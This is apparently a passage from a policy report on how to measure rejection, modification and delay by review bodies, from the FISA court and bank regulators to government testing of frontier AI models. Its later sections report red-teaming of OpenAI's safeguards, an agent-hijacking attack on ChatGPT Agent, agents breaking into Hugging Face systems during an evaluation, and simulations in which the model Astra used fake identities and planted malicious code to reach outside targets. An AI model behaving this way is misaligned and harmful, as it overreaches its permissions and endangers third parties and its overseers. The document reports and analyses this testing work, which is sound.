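| Applications decided | 328 | 307 | 257 |
| Granted without substantive change | 243 (74%) | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 71 (22%) | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | 13 (4%) | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Denied, or dropped after a warning | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The Justice Department also counts final filings. In 2025 it filed 254 applications, 250 of them for electronic surveillance. It withdrew none of those 250, and the court approved them all, changing eight (about 3%). If the count starts from drafts, the court changed, cut down or refused 100 of 257 (39%). The three refusals account for the difference between the 257 drafts and the 254 final filings, so the government presumably dropped those drafts after a warning.

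Walton had written that the government alters or even withholds many drafts, often after a signal from a judge. The newer counts suggest that alteration is common but withholding is rare, with at most four drafts withheld in three years. Outsiders would have been wrong to assume that the old approval rate left out many secret refusals.

These figures do not show why the share of unchanged applications fell in 2025. The judges may have become stricter, the drafts may have got worse, or the mix of cases may have changed. *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) reports that Judge James Boasberg, who sat on the court from 2014 to 2021, told a conference in March 2026 that about 20% of applications must be modified before approval. That matches 2023 and 2024 but is well below the figure for 2025.

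#### Are the changes important?

*The Data on FISA Warrants* (Brenner, 2013) took Walton's figure as proof that the court "bounces" a quarter of applications. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, had long said that the court was demanding. But many of the changes may be trivial. Walton left out typing errors, but conceded that it can be a "judgment call" whether a change is substantial and whether the court alone caused it.

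The definition in use since 2015 is clearer. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, a modification may add a reporting requirement, change the description of the target, alter the rules limiting what the government keeps and shares, or shorten the surveillance. A demand for one extra report therefore counts as much as a large cut in duration. The definition excludes cases in which the court made the government supply more facts but did not change the proposed order. Requiring those facts may be some of the most useful work a judge does. Boasberg gave the example of asking how the agency knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a particular computer.

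The count also gives large and small cases equal weight. In 2023 the court received three certifications under section 702, the law that covers surveillance of foreigners abroad, and modified all three. These decisions barely change the rate, but they probably affected more people than all the year's other orders combined, because each certification covers a programme of surveillance rather than one suspect.

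Brenner thought FISC looked strict compared with the ordinary courts, which refused only 5 of 13,593 wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012. But he had no figure for how often judges changed ordinary warrants before approving them, so nobody could say whether FISC's 24.4% was high. Lin adds that critics can use the same figure against the court, since one that leaves 76% of applications unchanged might still be a rubber stamp.

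Applicants' selection of what to submit does not prove that the court scrutinizes applications either, because Clarke's argument applies to any standard that applicants can predict. If the judges refused only applications with a missing page, government lawyers would soon stop leaving pages out, and the court would approve everything. Its record would look the same as that of a demanding court whose refusals had taught the lawyers to be scrupulous. The approval rate, which is the critics' best statistic, therefore supports neither them nor the court's defenders. Clarke recommends looking at the substance of what the court approves.

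### Bank mergers and the quiet withdrawal

American banks need a federal regulator's permission to merge. The Federal Reserve declined none of the 3,819 merger applications it received between 2006 and 2017, though applicants withdrew about 13% of them, according to a letter from Fed chairman Jerome Powell reported by Banking Dive. Axios' *Warren plan targets bank mergers* notes that it is unclear how the Fed would have ruled on the 503 withdrawn applications.

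Bank regulators used to reject mergers more openly. In *Modernizing Bank Merger Review* (2020), Kress, a former Fed lawyer, counts 31 formal rejections between 1960 and 1965, and 63 by the Federal Reserve between 1972 and 1982 on competition grounds alone. He writes that the agencies effectively stopped issuing denials in the late 1990s, and he found none after 2003. Approval rates were around 90% in the earlier decades too, so someone who followed only those rates could easily have missed the change.

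The Federal Reserve (2014) explained in a letter to banks that if its staff intend to recommend a denial, they tell the applicant first so that it can withdraw. Applicants withdrew about 700 filings from 2009 to 2012, and more than a third of these had problems that would have led staff to recommend denial. There were no formal denials in those four years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Semiannual Report on Banking Applications Activity* (2014).

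For some later periods, the Fed separated withdrawals that involved a problem from other withdrawals. The figures in the next table come from that report, from two news items including the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Details Approvals, Withdrawals of Applications* (2015), and from the Federal Reserve's *Banking Applications Semiannual Report* (2025). They cover proposals of every kind, including new branches and mergers.

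| | Proposals | Denied | Withdrawn | Withdrawn with a known problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2014 | 630 | 1 | 42 | 12 |
| Second half of 2014 | 629 | 0 | 52 | 17 |
| First half of 2016 | 625 | 0 | 42 | 22 |
| Second half of 2024 | 422 | 0 | 15 | 9 |

The Fed denied 1 of these 2,306 proposals, or 0.04%. Adding the 60 problem withdrawals raises the figure to 2.6%, and adding every withdrawal raises it to 6.6%. The 2.6% figure is probably the best estimate of how often the Fed stopped a proposal after submission, but it is a little uncertain because staff may not have told every applicant that approval was unlikely. The ABA Banking Journal reports that staff had told the 22 applicants counted for 2016, but the Fed says only that the nine proposals counted for 2024 raised issues under the law.

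Many withdrawals have nothing to do with the regulator. In the first half of 2014, banks withdrew 30 of the 42 proposals without any input from the Fed. According to Kress, Powell has also suggested that approval rates dipped after the financial crisis because several banks would bid for the same failed bank and the losers then withdrew their applications. Counting those losers as having failed the review would be a mistake.

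The Fed has published two different counts of cases from 2009 to 2012. Its 2014 letter gave about 7,000 filings, while its report nine months later listed 5,389 proposals, of which 661 were withdrawn. The withdrawal rate is 10% on the letter's figures and 12% on the report's. The figures presumably differ because a single proposal can involve filings under several laws.

In 2024 the Federal Reserve approved 99 merger applications and applicants withdrew 13, a withdrawal rate of about 12%, compared with 6% for applications of all kinds. The withdrawal rate for mergers fell to about 6% in 2025, according to the Fed's *Bank Applications and M&A*. The Fed denied only one application of any type in those two years.

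Regulators discourage some mergers before banks file an application. The Fed reviewed 12 proposals through its formal pre-filing process in the second half of 2024, and not all such proposals lead to an application. Kress writes that mostly small firms use this process, while larger banks sound out regulators in private. The chief executive of BB&T, which completed a $66 billion merger with SunTrust in 2019, said several senior regulators had told him there was no legal reason to object. There is no public count of the deals that banks abandon after regulators discourage them in private.

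#### Two readings of the same practice

The industry and its critics largely agree that this is how the process works. American Banker's *It's a myth that regulators rubber-stamp bank M&A*, an opinion piece in a banking trade paper, presents the industry's view that banks know the standards and don't apply for mergers that would fail them. On this view, a low number of denials doesn't mean that review has failed, just as speed cameras near a school can issue few tickets because drivers know about them and slow down. Banks have an interest in this account, since a private warning spares them the bad publicity of a denial. But the article also complains that regulators can block mergers without recording their reasons and that banks have no effective appeal, which suggests that the regulators are far from compliant.

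Its suggestion that banks don't withdraw applications heading for quick approval is too strong, because 30 of the 42 withdrawals in early 2014 came without any input from the Fed.

Its best example is a law from 1999 that bars acquisitions which would leave a bank with more than 10% of US insured deposits. Regulators have never denied an application on this ground, because no bank has filed one that would break the limit. Outsiders can check whether any bank has exceeded a numerical limit through an acquisition, so the lack of denials does little harm to public confidence in the rule. It is much harder to check whether regulators have properly applied a vaguer test, such as whether a merger threatens financial stability or serves the community.

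Kress thinks regulators neglect those vaguer tests. In a letter to another bank regulator, Kress (2025) attached his earlier description of merger review as a "check-the-box" exercise with an implicit presumption of approval. He also argues that private warnings weaken the review, because officials who have encouraged a merger are reluctant to change their minds when public objections arrive. A withdrawal leaves no public record of what was wrong with the proposal, and courts cannot review it as they could a denial. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute also give their findings to developers in private, so they run similar risks.

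Kress calls the approval record "by no means conclusive" and relies more on studies that link bank mergers to more expensive credit, higher fees and branch closures. Those studies are better evidence that regulators approved some harmful mergers, but they cannot show how many worse ones regulators prevented.

### Drug refusals that later become approvals

The FDA refuses much more often than FISC or the Fed, at least at first. Its approval rate for new molecular entities (drugs whose active ingredient is new to the market) has varied widely. *Are the Days of FDA Approving 'Basically Everything' Falling by the Wayside?* (Brennan, 2015) reports that the agency approved 20 and rejected 20 in 2008. The approval rate was 44% in 2009, 86% in 2011, 60% in 2013 and 88% in 2014.

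Drug applications may be refused more often partly because a company cannot redo a disappointing trial in a week, as a government lawyer can redraft a surveillance application. The company has also already paid for the trials by the time it applies, so it has little reason not to apply even if its chances are poor.

By August 2015, the FDA had rejected only 3 of 28 new molecular entities, and some people suspected that it had become lenient. Its acting commissioner, Stephen Ostroff, credited new review pathways and much better applications. People in the industry pointed out that companies were meeting the agency earlier in development, which gives them a chance to learn what it will object to. The approval rate alone cannot show which explanation is right. It is also unstable with so few cases, since one more rejection would have lowered it by about three percentage points.

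After the FDA refuses a drug, the company can answer the agency's objections and apply again. The FDA rejected Addyi, a drug for low libido in women, twice before approving it in 2015. A count of decisions would include two refusals and one approval, while a count of drugs would include one approval.

A review body's rejection rate depends on how rejections are counted. Suppose the FDA considers ten drugs and approves five in the first round. Three of the other five are resubmitted and approved, and two are never resubmitted. The rejection rate could be reported as 50% of drugs in the first round, 38% of all applications decided (5 of 13), or 20% of drugs in the end.

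The reasons for refusal differ too. When the FDA sent out three refusals in about a week in October 2015, it wanted more clinical data from AstraZeneca and more information about product quality from Shire, so the cluster was weaker evidence of a turn towards strictness than it looked. A drug that may not work and a drug with incomplete quality documents each add one refusal to the count. Since 2025 the FDA has published refusal letters, which should make it easier for outsiders to sort refusals by reason, but the letters don't cover drugs that companies abandoned before applying.

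### The same cases counted four ways

In a hypothetical year, developers approach an AI review body with a legal veto to discuss 120 models. They drop 20 after informal talks and submit the other 100, then withdraw 10 of those before a decision. Of the remaining 90, the reviewer rejects 1, approves 30 after changes and approves 59 as submitted.

| Count as a rejection | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
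| Formal rejections only | 90 final decisions | 1.1% |
| Rejections and withdrawals | 100 submissions | 11% |
| Rejections, withdrawals and approvals after changes | 100 submissions | 41% |
| All of these, and models dropped after informal talks | 120 models discussed | 51% |

The rate rises more than fortyfold although nobody has behaved differently. The first figure measures only how often the body uses its veto. The last comes closest to measuring how often a model did not go ahead as the developer first proposed, but using it to measure the reviewer's effect attributes all of those outcomes to the reviewer. Suppose developers withdrew 6 of the 10 models for commercial reasons, 20 of the 30 changes were trivial, and developers would have dropped 10 of the 20 abandoned models anyway. Then the reviewer made a real difference to 25 of the 120 models, or 21%.

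Even that figure leaves out deterrence, because any model a developer fixed before the first conversation is probably among the 59 the reviewer approved as submitted.

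## What the record of AI model reviews shows so far

No official reviewer of frontier models publishes statistics as complete as those of FISC or the Federal Reserve. The American record consists of one total, press reports and remarks by company executives. Most of what outsiders know about British testing comes from documents written by developers, and China's regulator reports only the services that passed.

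### More than 40 American evaluations

In May 2026 the Commerce Department said that CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments, Tom's Hardware reported. Some covered unreleased models, but the department did not say how many. Others probably covered models already on the market, because CAISI also tests foreign systems and has attacked at least one OpenAI product after its release. The number of pre-release reviews is therefore probably below 40, possibly well below. There is also no public count of assessments that led CAISI to object to anything.

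Suppose, for the sake of argument, that none did. If each review independently has a chance p of drawing an objection, the chance of seeing no objections in n reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Reviews, none with an objection | Objection rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
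| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

(For more than about 20 reviews, 3/n is a good approximation.)

Forty clean reviews would therefore be consistent with a true objection rate anywhere from zero to about 7%. If only 15 of the 40 were pre-release reviews, the upper bound for those would be 18%. The upper bound would also rise if the centre had tested several versions of the same model, because a second clean result on nearly the same model adds little information.

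The bound applies to the share of models that draw an objection, and the share that are dangerous could be much larger. If the centre never raises a false alarm and catches half of the dangerous models, 40 clean reviews would be compatible with up to 14% of models being dangerous. If it catches only 9% of them, like the imaginary Body C, up to 80% could be dangerous.

### Secrecy since June

Outsiders could once check some of the centre's work because it published assessment reports. According to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop until the administration had implemented Executive Order 14409. The article is dated June 9, a week after Trump signed the executive order. It describes the 40 or more evaluations as published, whereas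 the Commerce Department had called them completed. The department's wording is safer to rely on, so it is unclear how many reports the public saw.

The administration finished its testing framework in August, but in November, after the order's deadlines had passed, the centre was still publishing nothing. The Associated Press reported that month that members of Congress had been asking why since August.

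Only selected companies have seen the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of its contents, based on accounts from people briefed at the White House. The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose weights the developer does not share) with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state of the art" or a national security risk. During the government's 30 days with the model, the framework would restrict employees' access to it, keep it in a high-security environment and require detailed logs of who used it.

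Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing late makes the results more relevant, because the model reviewers test is very similar to the one customers will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems.

A rejection rate is harder to define when various officials take part in the review instead of a single office, as they do here, because it may be unclear whose objection counts. If one agency is worried and another is satisfied, the government may never make a decision to record.

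Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for records of the policy, and in September the government released 132 pages, but the lawsuit has added little. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the disclosure as "very partly" revealing.

### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The two best-documented American interventions began in June 2026, before the framework existed. The first concerned Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one underlying Anthropic model. Fable is for the general public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and a narrower set of users.

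According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House had already opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to an earlier Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, citing security. It also worried that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to also serve government customers, which Anthropic denied. So even this early objection was not only about danger to the public.

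In June, Amazon flagged a jailbreak of the new model. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic disabled them for all users, including Americans. On June 26, Anthropic said it could again offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Access to Fable took longer to restore. By July 10, the latest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had received "nods" from the government before wide release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026).

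### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of government had tested and approved it. The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release the model at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

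OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it began a limited preview for partners whose participation it had shared with the government. In its announcement, OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, because it keeps tools from businesses and from people who defend computer systems. Altman also disliked having the government choose his customers, though he thought extensive safety testing was reasonable, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

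Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that it would release the model generally on Thursday, July 9 (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). That is 13 days after the preview began. Altman had told staff in June that he hoped to release the model a couple of weeks after the preview, so the restriction lasted about as long as he had expected. The White House said on July 7 that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision.

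### Rejection, recall, delay or conditional approval

The order against Anthropic looks most like a recall, since people were already using both models. But the government formally barred only foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut out everyone else. The order could therefore be recorded as a restriction on users, based on the official act, or as two models taken offline, based on the consequences. Mythos 5 was in effect conditionally approved after June 26, and Fable's case looked more like a temporary suspension once the model returned. None of these labels means "rejection" in the sense of a reviewer refusing to let a new model onto the market.

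The GPT-5.6 case was a delay to the general release and a conditional approval of the limited one. By the White House's account, it was neither, because OpenAI decided voluntarily after a request. That account is legally correct but probably understates the pressure on OpenAI. The request came less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models offline, and Lutnick reportedly expected agencies to approve the model.

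The American rejection rate varies greatly with the choice of label. Four models feature most clearly in public accounts of government intervention or review between June and September 2026: Mythos 5, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and OpenAI's later model Astra, which the government reviewed without a reported objection. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could also count as one case, since they share an underlying model and fell under the same order.

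| Count as a rejection | Out of 4 models | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as one case |
|---|---|---|
| Formal refusals under the review scheme | 0% | 0% |
| Orders that led to a model going offline | 50% | 33% |
| Those orders, and requests to limit a launch | 75% | 67% |

Adding the earlier objection to wider access to Mythos as a fifth case would raise the 75% to 80%.

None of these percentages estimates how often the government objects to models in general. People know about these cases largely because they made the news, and a model that passed review without trouble is much less likely to do so. Dividing the three interventions by CAISI's 40 assessments to get 7.5% would not give a valid rate either. The Commerce Department reported the 40 assessments in May, before any of the interventions, and officials elsewhere in government made the decisions to intervene.

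### How much the testers mattered

CAISI seems to have had little influence on either intervention. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as only marginally involved. The Commerce Department formally issued the order against Anthropic, but in Transformer's account the decision came out of a contest for influence around the president that included former AI czar David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and his staff appear to have tested it days before it went offline, but their results apparently had little effect on the outcome. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

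Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request to OpenAI. Axios reported in July that government and industry had no agreed scale for how severe a jailbreak must be to warrant raising the alarm. One of its sources thought such a scale might have prevented the export controls.

A third OpenAI release makes it harder to see a consistent technical standard. On June 22, ten days after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that it rivalled Mythos's capabilities but met little political resistance. If capability alone had triggered the order, OpenAI should have received one too. The jailbreak that Amazon flagged may explain the difference, since a capable model is more dangerous when its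 safeguards fail. GPT-5.5-Cyber may also have reached fewer people. But Anthropic was in a wider dispute with the administration at the time, so politics is also a plausible explanation.

Some evidence points the other way. A source told Axios that the government intervened over GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Officials must have learned about that capability from someone's tests, though possibly OpenAI's own, since the company had been showing them what the model could do. Other agencies may have run classified tests that shaped the decisions. Transformer's article argues for a stronger CAISI and relies partly on two unnamed sources, so it isn't a neutral history. Still, its account of the Anthropic decision is detailed and fits what Axios reported about the lack of a shared scale.

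The interventions are better evidence that the American government is willing to act than that its testers can find danger. An outside company flagged the jailbreak that led to the Anthropic order, and the June events would have been just as likely whether the official testers' detection rate was high or low.

### Astra and the delay that OpenAI chose

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Altman confirmed that month that the administration had reviewed the model before release. He told Axios that the process was voluntary, adding "But we of course did it", and called it productive (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). The article does not describe what the reviewers tested or found.

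Astra was also delayed, but the delay appears to have been OpenAI's decision rather than a result of the review. In August OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its own safety policy, and that it would slow the model's development. A White House official said that the company had "informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", according to Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra*.

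OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen and test protections over several weeks, both against people misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions by itself. The company had also paused some training for two weeks after AI agents running one of its cyber evaluations broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

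Deterrence could still explain part of the delay. After the GPT-5.6 episode, Altman said on television that developers want to be confident in their safety claims, because otherwise "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and a company in that position might well fix a model before showing it to the government. But OpenAI's own policy required stronger safeguards at the critical level, and the Hugging Face incident gave it another reason for caution. A source had also told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic's models went offline. Official review may have made OpenAI somewhat more careful with Astra, but the evidence doesn't support attributing the whole delay to review.

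### What British testers found and OpenAI changed

The best public evidence that official testing changes AI products comes from the work of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI tested the company's protections against biological misuse. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5.

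OpenAI gave the testers far more access than an ordinary customer gets, including unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and OpenAI's internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous requests. OpenAI turned off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that the testers could attack one part at a time. The two teams met about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again.

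AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI made several kinds of change:

- It fixed product settings that let users put in or extract malicious content without triggering moderation.
- It improved its monitoring against universal jailbreaks that AISI had found by hand and with automated attacks.
- It gave some of its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content, further training.
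- It corrected weaknesses in how it enforced its policies.

AISI judged that the full moderation system became substantially stronger during the work. By the end, universal attacks needed sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban the account before they finished.

This is much more informative than a count of approvals because it links specific findings to specific fixes. But OpenAI doesn't say how serious each flaw was, and it has an interest in making the partnership look good. Real attackers would also have had difficulty finding some of the flaws without the testers' privileged access, so fixing them may have prevented less harm than readers would infer from the number of reports.

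OpenAI also doesn't say which flaws its other testers would have caught. It ran three other testing campaigns on its biological safeguards, lasting more than 5,000 hours in total. AISI still reported more than a dozen flaws, so its work probably added something, but a few more weeks of internal testing might have found several of them. An auditor would also struggle to decide how many cases to count, because the work was a continuing collaboration that OpenAI did not tie to any one launch. The auditor could count one collaboration, two products or a dozen findings.

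#### A finding that did not stop a release

AISI's work on Astra had a different result. Researchers built simulations in which the model had to solve very hard cybersecurity exercises and had internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. They tested whether it would attack outside targets to get the answer, looking in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people build on. Other AI models simulated everything the model did, so it could not harm any real system.

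OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document it publishes with the model, reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits. Astra sometimes created fake identities, or built up trust with useful contributions before submitting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 of 500. AISI found no cases in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research without being prompted to.

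OpenAI's own test results were more reassuring. In *Path to Astra*, it reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of runs of one simulated exercise, while Astra never tried. But a September 28 post listed by UK AISI said that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in its simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Both results can be true because the exercises differ, but without the British test, readers would have had a more favorable view of Astra than the evidence supports.

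Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and AISI does not yet know how much that affected its behaviour. If the model attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they are not real, the finding is much less worrying.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, but the finding may prevent harm by changing how people use the model. A security company that reads the card has good reason to state explicitly that the internet is off limits, because doing so reduced the attacks from 12% of runs to 0.4% in the simulations. Counting only changes to the model would leave out this benefit.

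### Why American findings are missing from the cards

Transformer compared Britain's AISI and America's CAISI using system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none from CAISI. This is some evidence that AISI found more. AISI also had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, according to Transformer, which counted part of a government loan to CAISI.

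But CAISI's findings do not always appear where an outsider would look. In July 2025 it had early access to ChatGPT Agent, and it later attacked the released product. According to OpenAI's 2025 account, CAISI found two new security flaws. Its staff at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them, but then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking technique, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to follow. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take over the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into.

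OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is a strong example of official testing leading to a repair, and one of CAISI's best-documented successes. A system card from launch day could not have included it, so judging CAISI by launch-day cards would miss it.

A real finding might also be missing from a card for other reasons. The developer writes the card and decides what to include. The finding may be classified, which is more likely for an American body that tests cyber capabilities than for one that works on ordinary safeguards. The centre may have tested how dangerous a model's abilities were and left the model's safeguards to others, in which case it would have few vulnerabilities to report. Since June, the centre has also been unable to publish its own version.

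Suppose, for illustration, that CAISI had found serious flaws in both sets of models, and that each finding had a 30% chance of appearing on the card. The chance that neither would appear is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, compared with 100% if CAISI had found nothing. The two missing mentions would therefore only about double the odds that it found nothing. If each finding had a 90% chance of appearing, they would multiply those odds by 100. Nobody outside the companies and CAISI knows the true figure, but the ChatGPT Agent case suggests that it is well below 90%.

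### China's list of successes

China's regulator handles far more cases than the American and British testers. Providers had completed filings for 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 748 by the end of 2025 and 796 by February 2026. These running totals cover public-facing services, so they are not comparable with CAISI's 40 assessments of models. An application that simply uses another company's filed model usually goes through a lighter local registration.

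The company tests its service first, following official technical guidance from 2024 that has since become a national standard. It must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and check the answers to at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers checked must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second limit stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. The company then submits its assessment to the regulator's provincial office, where officials run their own checks before the national regulator decides.

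A company that fails the review can adjust its service and try again. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that its model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. Staff asked other companies for advice, made changes partly by guesswork and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

Most of the 31 risks concern the content of answers, such as political material, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A completed filing is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, the main concern of the American scheme.

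The totals don't show an approval rate because they leave out services that failed, withdrew or are still waiting. The regulator's list grew by 446 services in 2025. That would be a pass rate of about 89% if 500 had applied, but about 22% if 2,000 had. Even the number of applicants would not be enough to calculate the rate, because some companies, like the one in Hangzhou, make a second attempt.

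The list's rapid growth also has several possible explanations. More companies may have applied, officials may have worked faster, or the regulator may have relaxed its standards. Companies may also have learned from one another what passes, as the Hangzhou company tried to do. That would raise the first-attempt pass rate whether the services had become safer or only better at answering the kinds of questions on the test.

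## Time in review: what a delay does and does not measure

Outsiders can often see how long a company held a model back, even when they cannot see what the reviewer decided. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) counts 19 days for the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. Neither figure measures how long anyone spent examining a model, because a single delay can include several kinds of waiting.

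### What a delay contains

Suppose a developer releases a model 40 days after submitting it for review. The model waited 12 days until testers were free, and they examined it for 10. The developer then took 11 days to fix a flaw, and senior officials took another 7 to agree to the release. More testers would shorten the 12-day wait. The 10-day examination might be long because the testers are thorough or because they are slow. The 11-day repair may account for most of the review's benefit, and cutting it could mean releasing the model with the flaw. The last 7 days improve safety only if the officials learn or arrange something useful in that time.

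Time in review is 29 days here because it excludes the developer's own work. The launch delay is different: if the developer had always planned to launch on day 30, the review delayed the launch by 10 days.

Real delays are harder to divide into examination, repairs and political hold-up. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get its models back online, and that the government relied on verbal evidence with no report of an expert evaluation, which sounds like a political hold-up. But Cato also notes that Fable came back with new guardrails that limit what it can do and pass more requests to weaker models, so some of the 19 days probably went on repairs. Examination was probably a small part, if Transformer is right that the official testers had little influence, but nobody has published a breakdown.

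The parts of a delay can also overlap. When the UK institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI strengthened them week by week, testing and repair happened at the same time. A useful log would record when each activity started and stopped, instead of assigning each day to a single activity.

### Why the average misleads

If a review body takes 10 days to examine a routine model and 40 days to examine a difficult one, its average review time will be 16 days when a fifth of its models are difficult and 25 days when half are. The average can therefore rise by more than half without the testers slowing down.

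Leaving out unfinished cases can distort the average even more. Suppose developers submit ten models. The body decides two of them after 10 days, two after 20 and one after 30. When its annual report is due, one of the remaining models has been waiting for 15 days and four for 60. The reported average is 18 days, because it covers only the five decided cases.

Survival analysis counts unfinished cases for as long as they were under observation. Medical researchers use it for patients who are still alive when a study ends. If n models are waiting just before a given day and d of them get a decision that day, the share still waiting is multiplied by 1 − d/n. The product of these factors up to any given day is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of models that wait longer than that.

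| Day of review | Still waiting just before | Decided that day | Estimated share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 20 | 7 | 2 | 57% |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 46% |

The recently submitted model counts on day 10, when the body could have decided it and did not. It drops out before day 20 because nobody knows yet what will happen to it then. The estimated median wait is 30 days, with 46% of models waiting longer. The median among decided cases is 20 days.

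The simple average also makes the body look slower when it clears its backlog. If the body decides the four old cases on day 61, the average for decided cases rises from 18 to 37 days.

Survival analysis assumes that cases which drop out would have continued much like the others. This is reasonable for a model still under review because it arrived two weeks before the report, but not for one that a developer withdrew after hearing that an objection was coming. A body with many withdrawals should instead report, for each day of review, what share of models it has approved by then, what share it has refused, and what share developers have withdrawn or are still waiting on.

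Developers also choose when the official review period starts. One might submit an unfinished model early and use the review as free testing, which lengthens the time in review without delaying the launch. Another might settle everything in informal talks before submitting, so the official figure omits weeks of real review.

The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Over that decade the agency gained deadlines and more staff, and companies may have submitted better applications, so the average alone cannot show which of these mattered. The 2001 average was still well above the FDA's ten-month target for an ordinary drug, presumably because a refusal counts as meeting the target, and the company then needs months to respond.

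### A regulator working against a clock

Carpenter and Grimmer (2007), in *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization*, modelled a regulator that watches evidence about a product build up and chooses when to approve it. Evidence of benefit arrives continuously, with noise. Evidence of harm arrives in rare jumps, such as a patient's heart attack. By time t the regulator has seen

X(t) = μt + σw(t) − (all harm observed so far),

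where μ is the product's true benefit per unit of time, w(t) is random noise and σ is the size of that noise. Harmful events occur at an average rate λ. The regulator knows neither μ nor λ, and estimates both from what it has seen. It approves the product when its estimate of benefit minus harm first reaches a threshold. The threshold includes the value of waiting for more evidence, because the regulator cannot take an approval back. Some products never reach it, and their cases never end.

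Carpenter and Grimmer model a deadline as a bonus that the regulator earns only if it approves the product in time. The bonus lowers the threshold for approval until the deadline, and afterwards the threshold jumps back up. A product that barely met the threshold on the last day would therefore fall short the next day. Among products still waiting, the chance of approval peaks just before the deadline and drops to zero immediately after it, though it can recover later.

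A larger bonus can only raise the chance of a wrongful approval. The risk is greater when harms are rare, because the regulator may not have seen any by the deadline. The deadline may still be worthwhile, because good products reach people sooner and that benefit can outweigh the additional mistakes.

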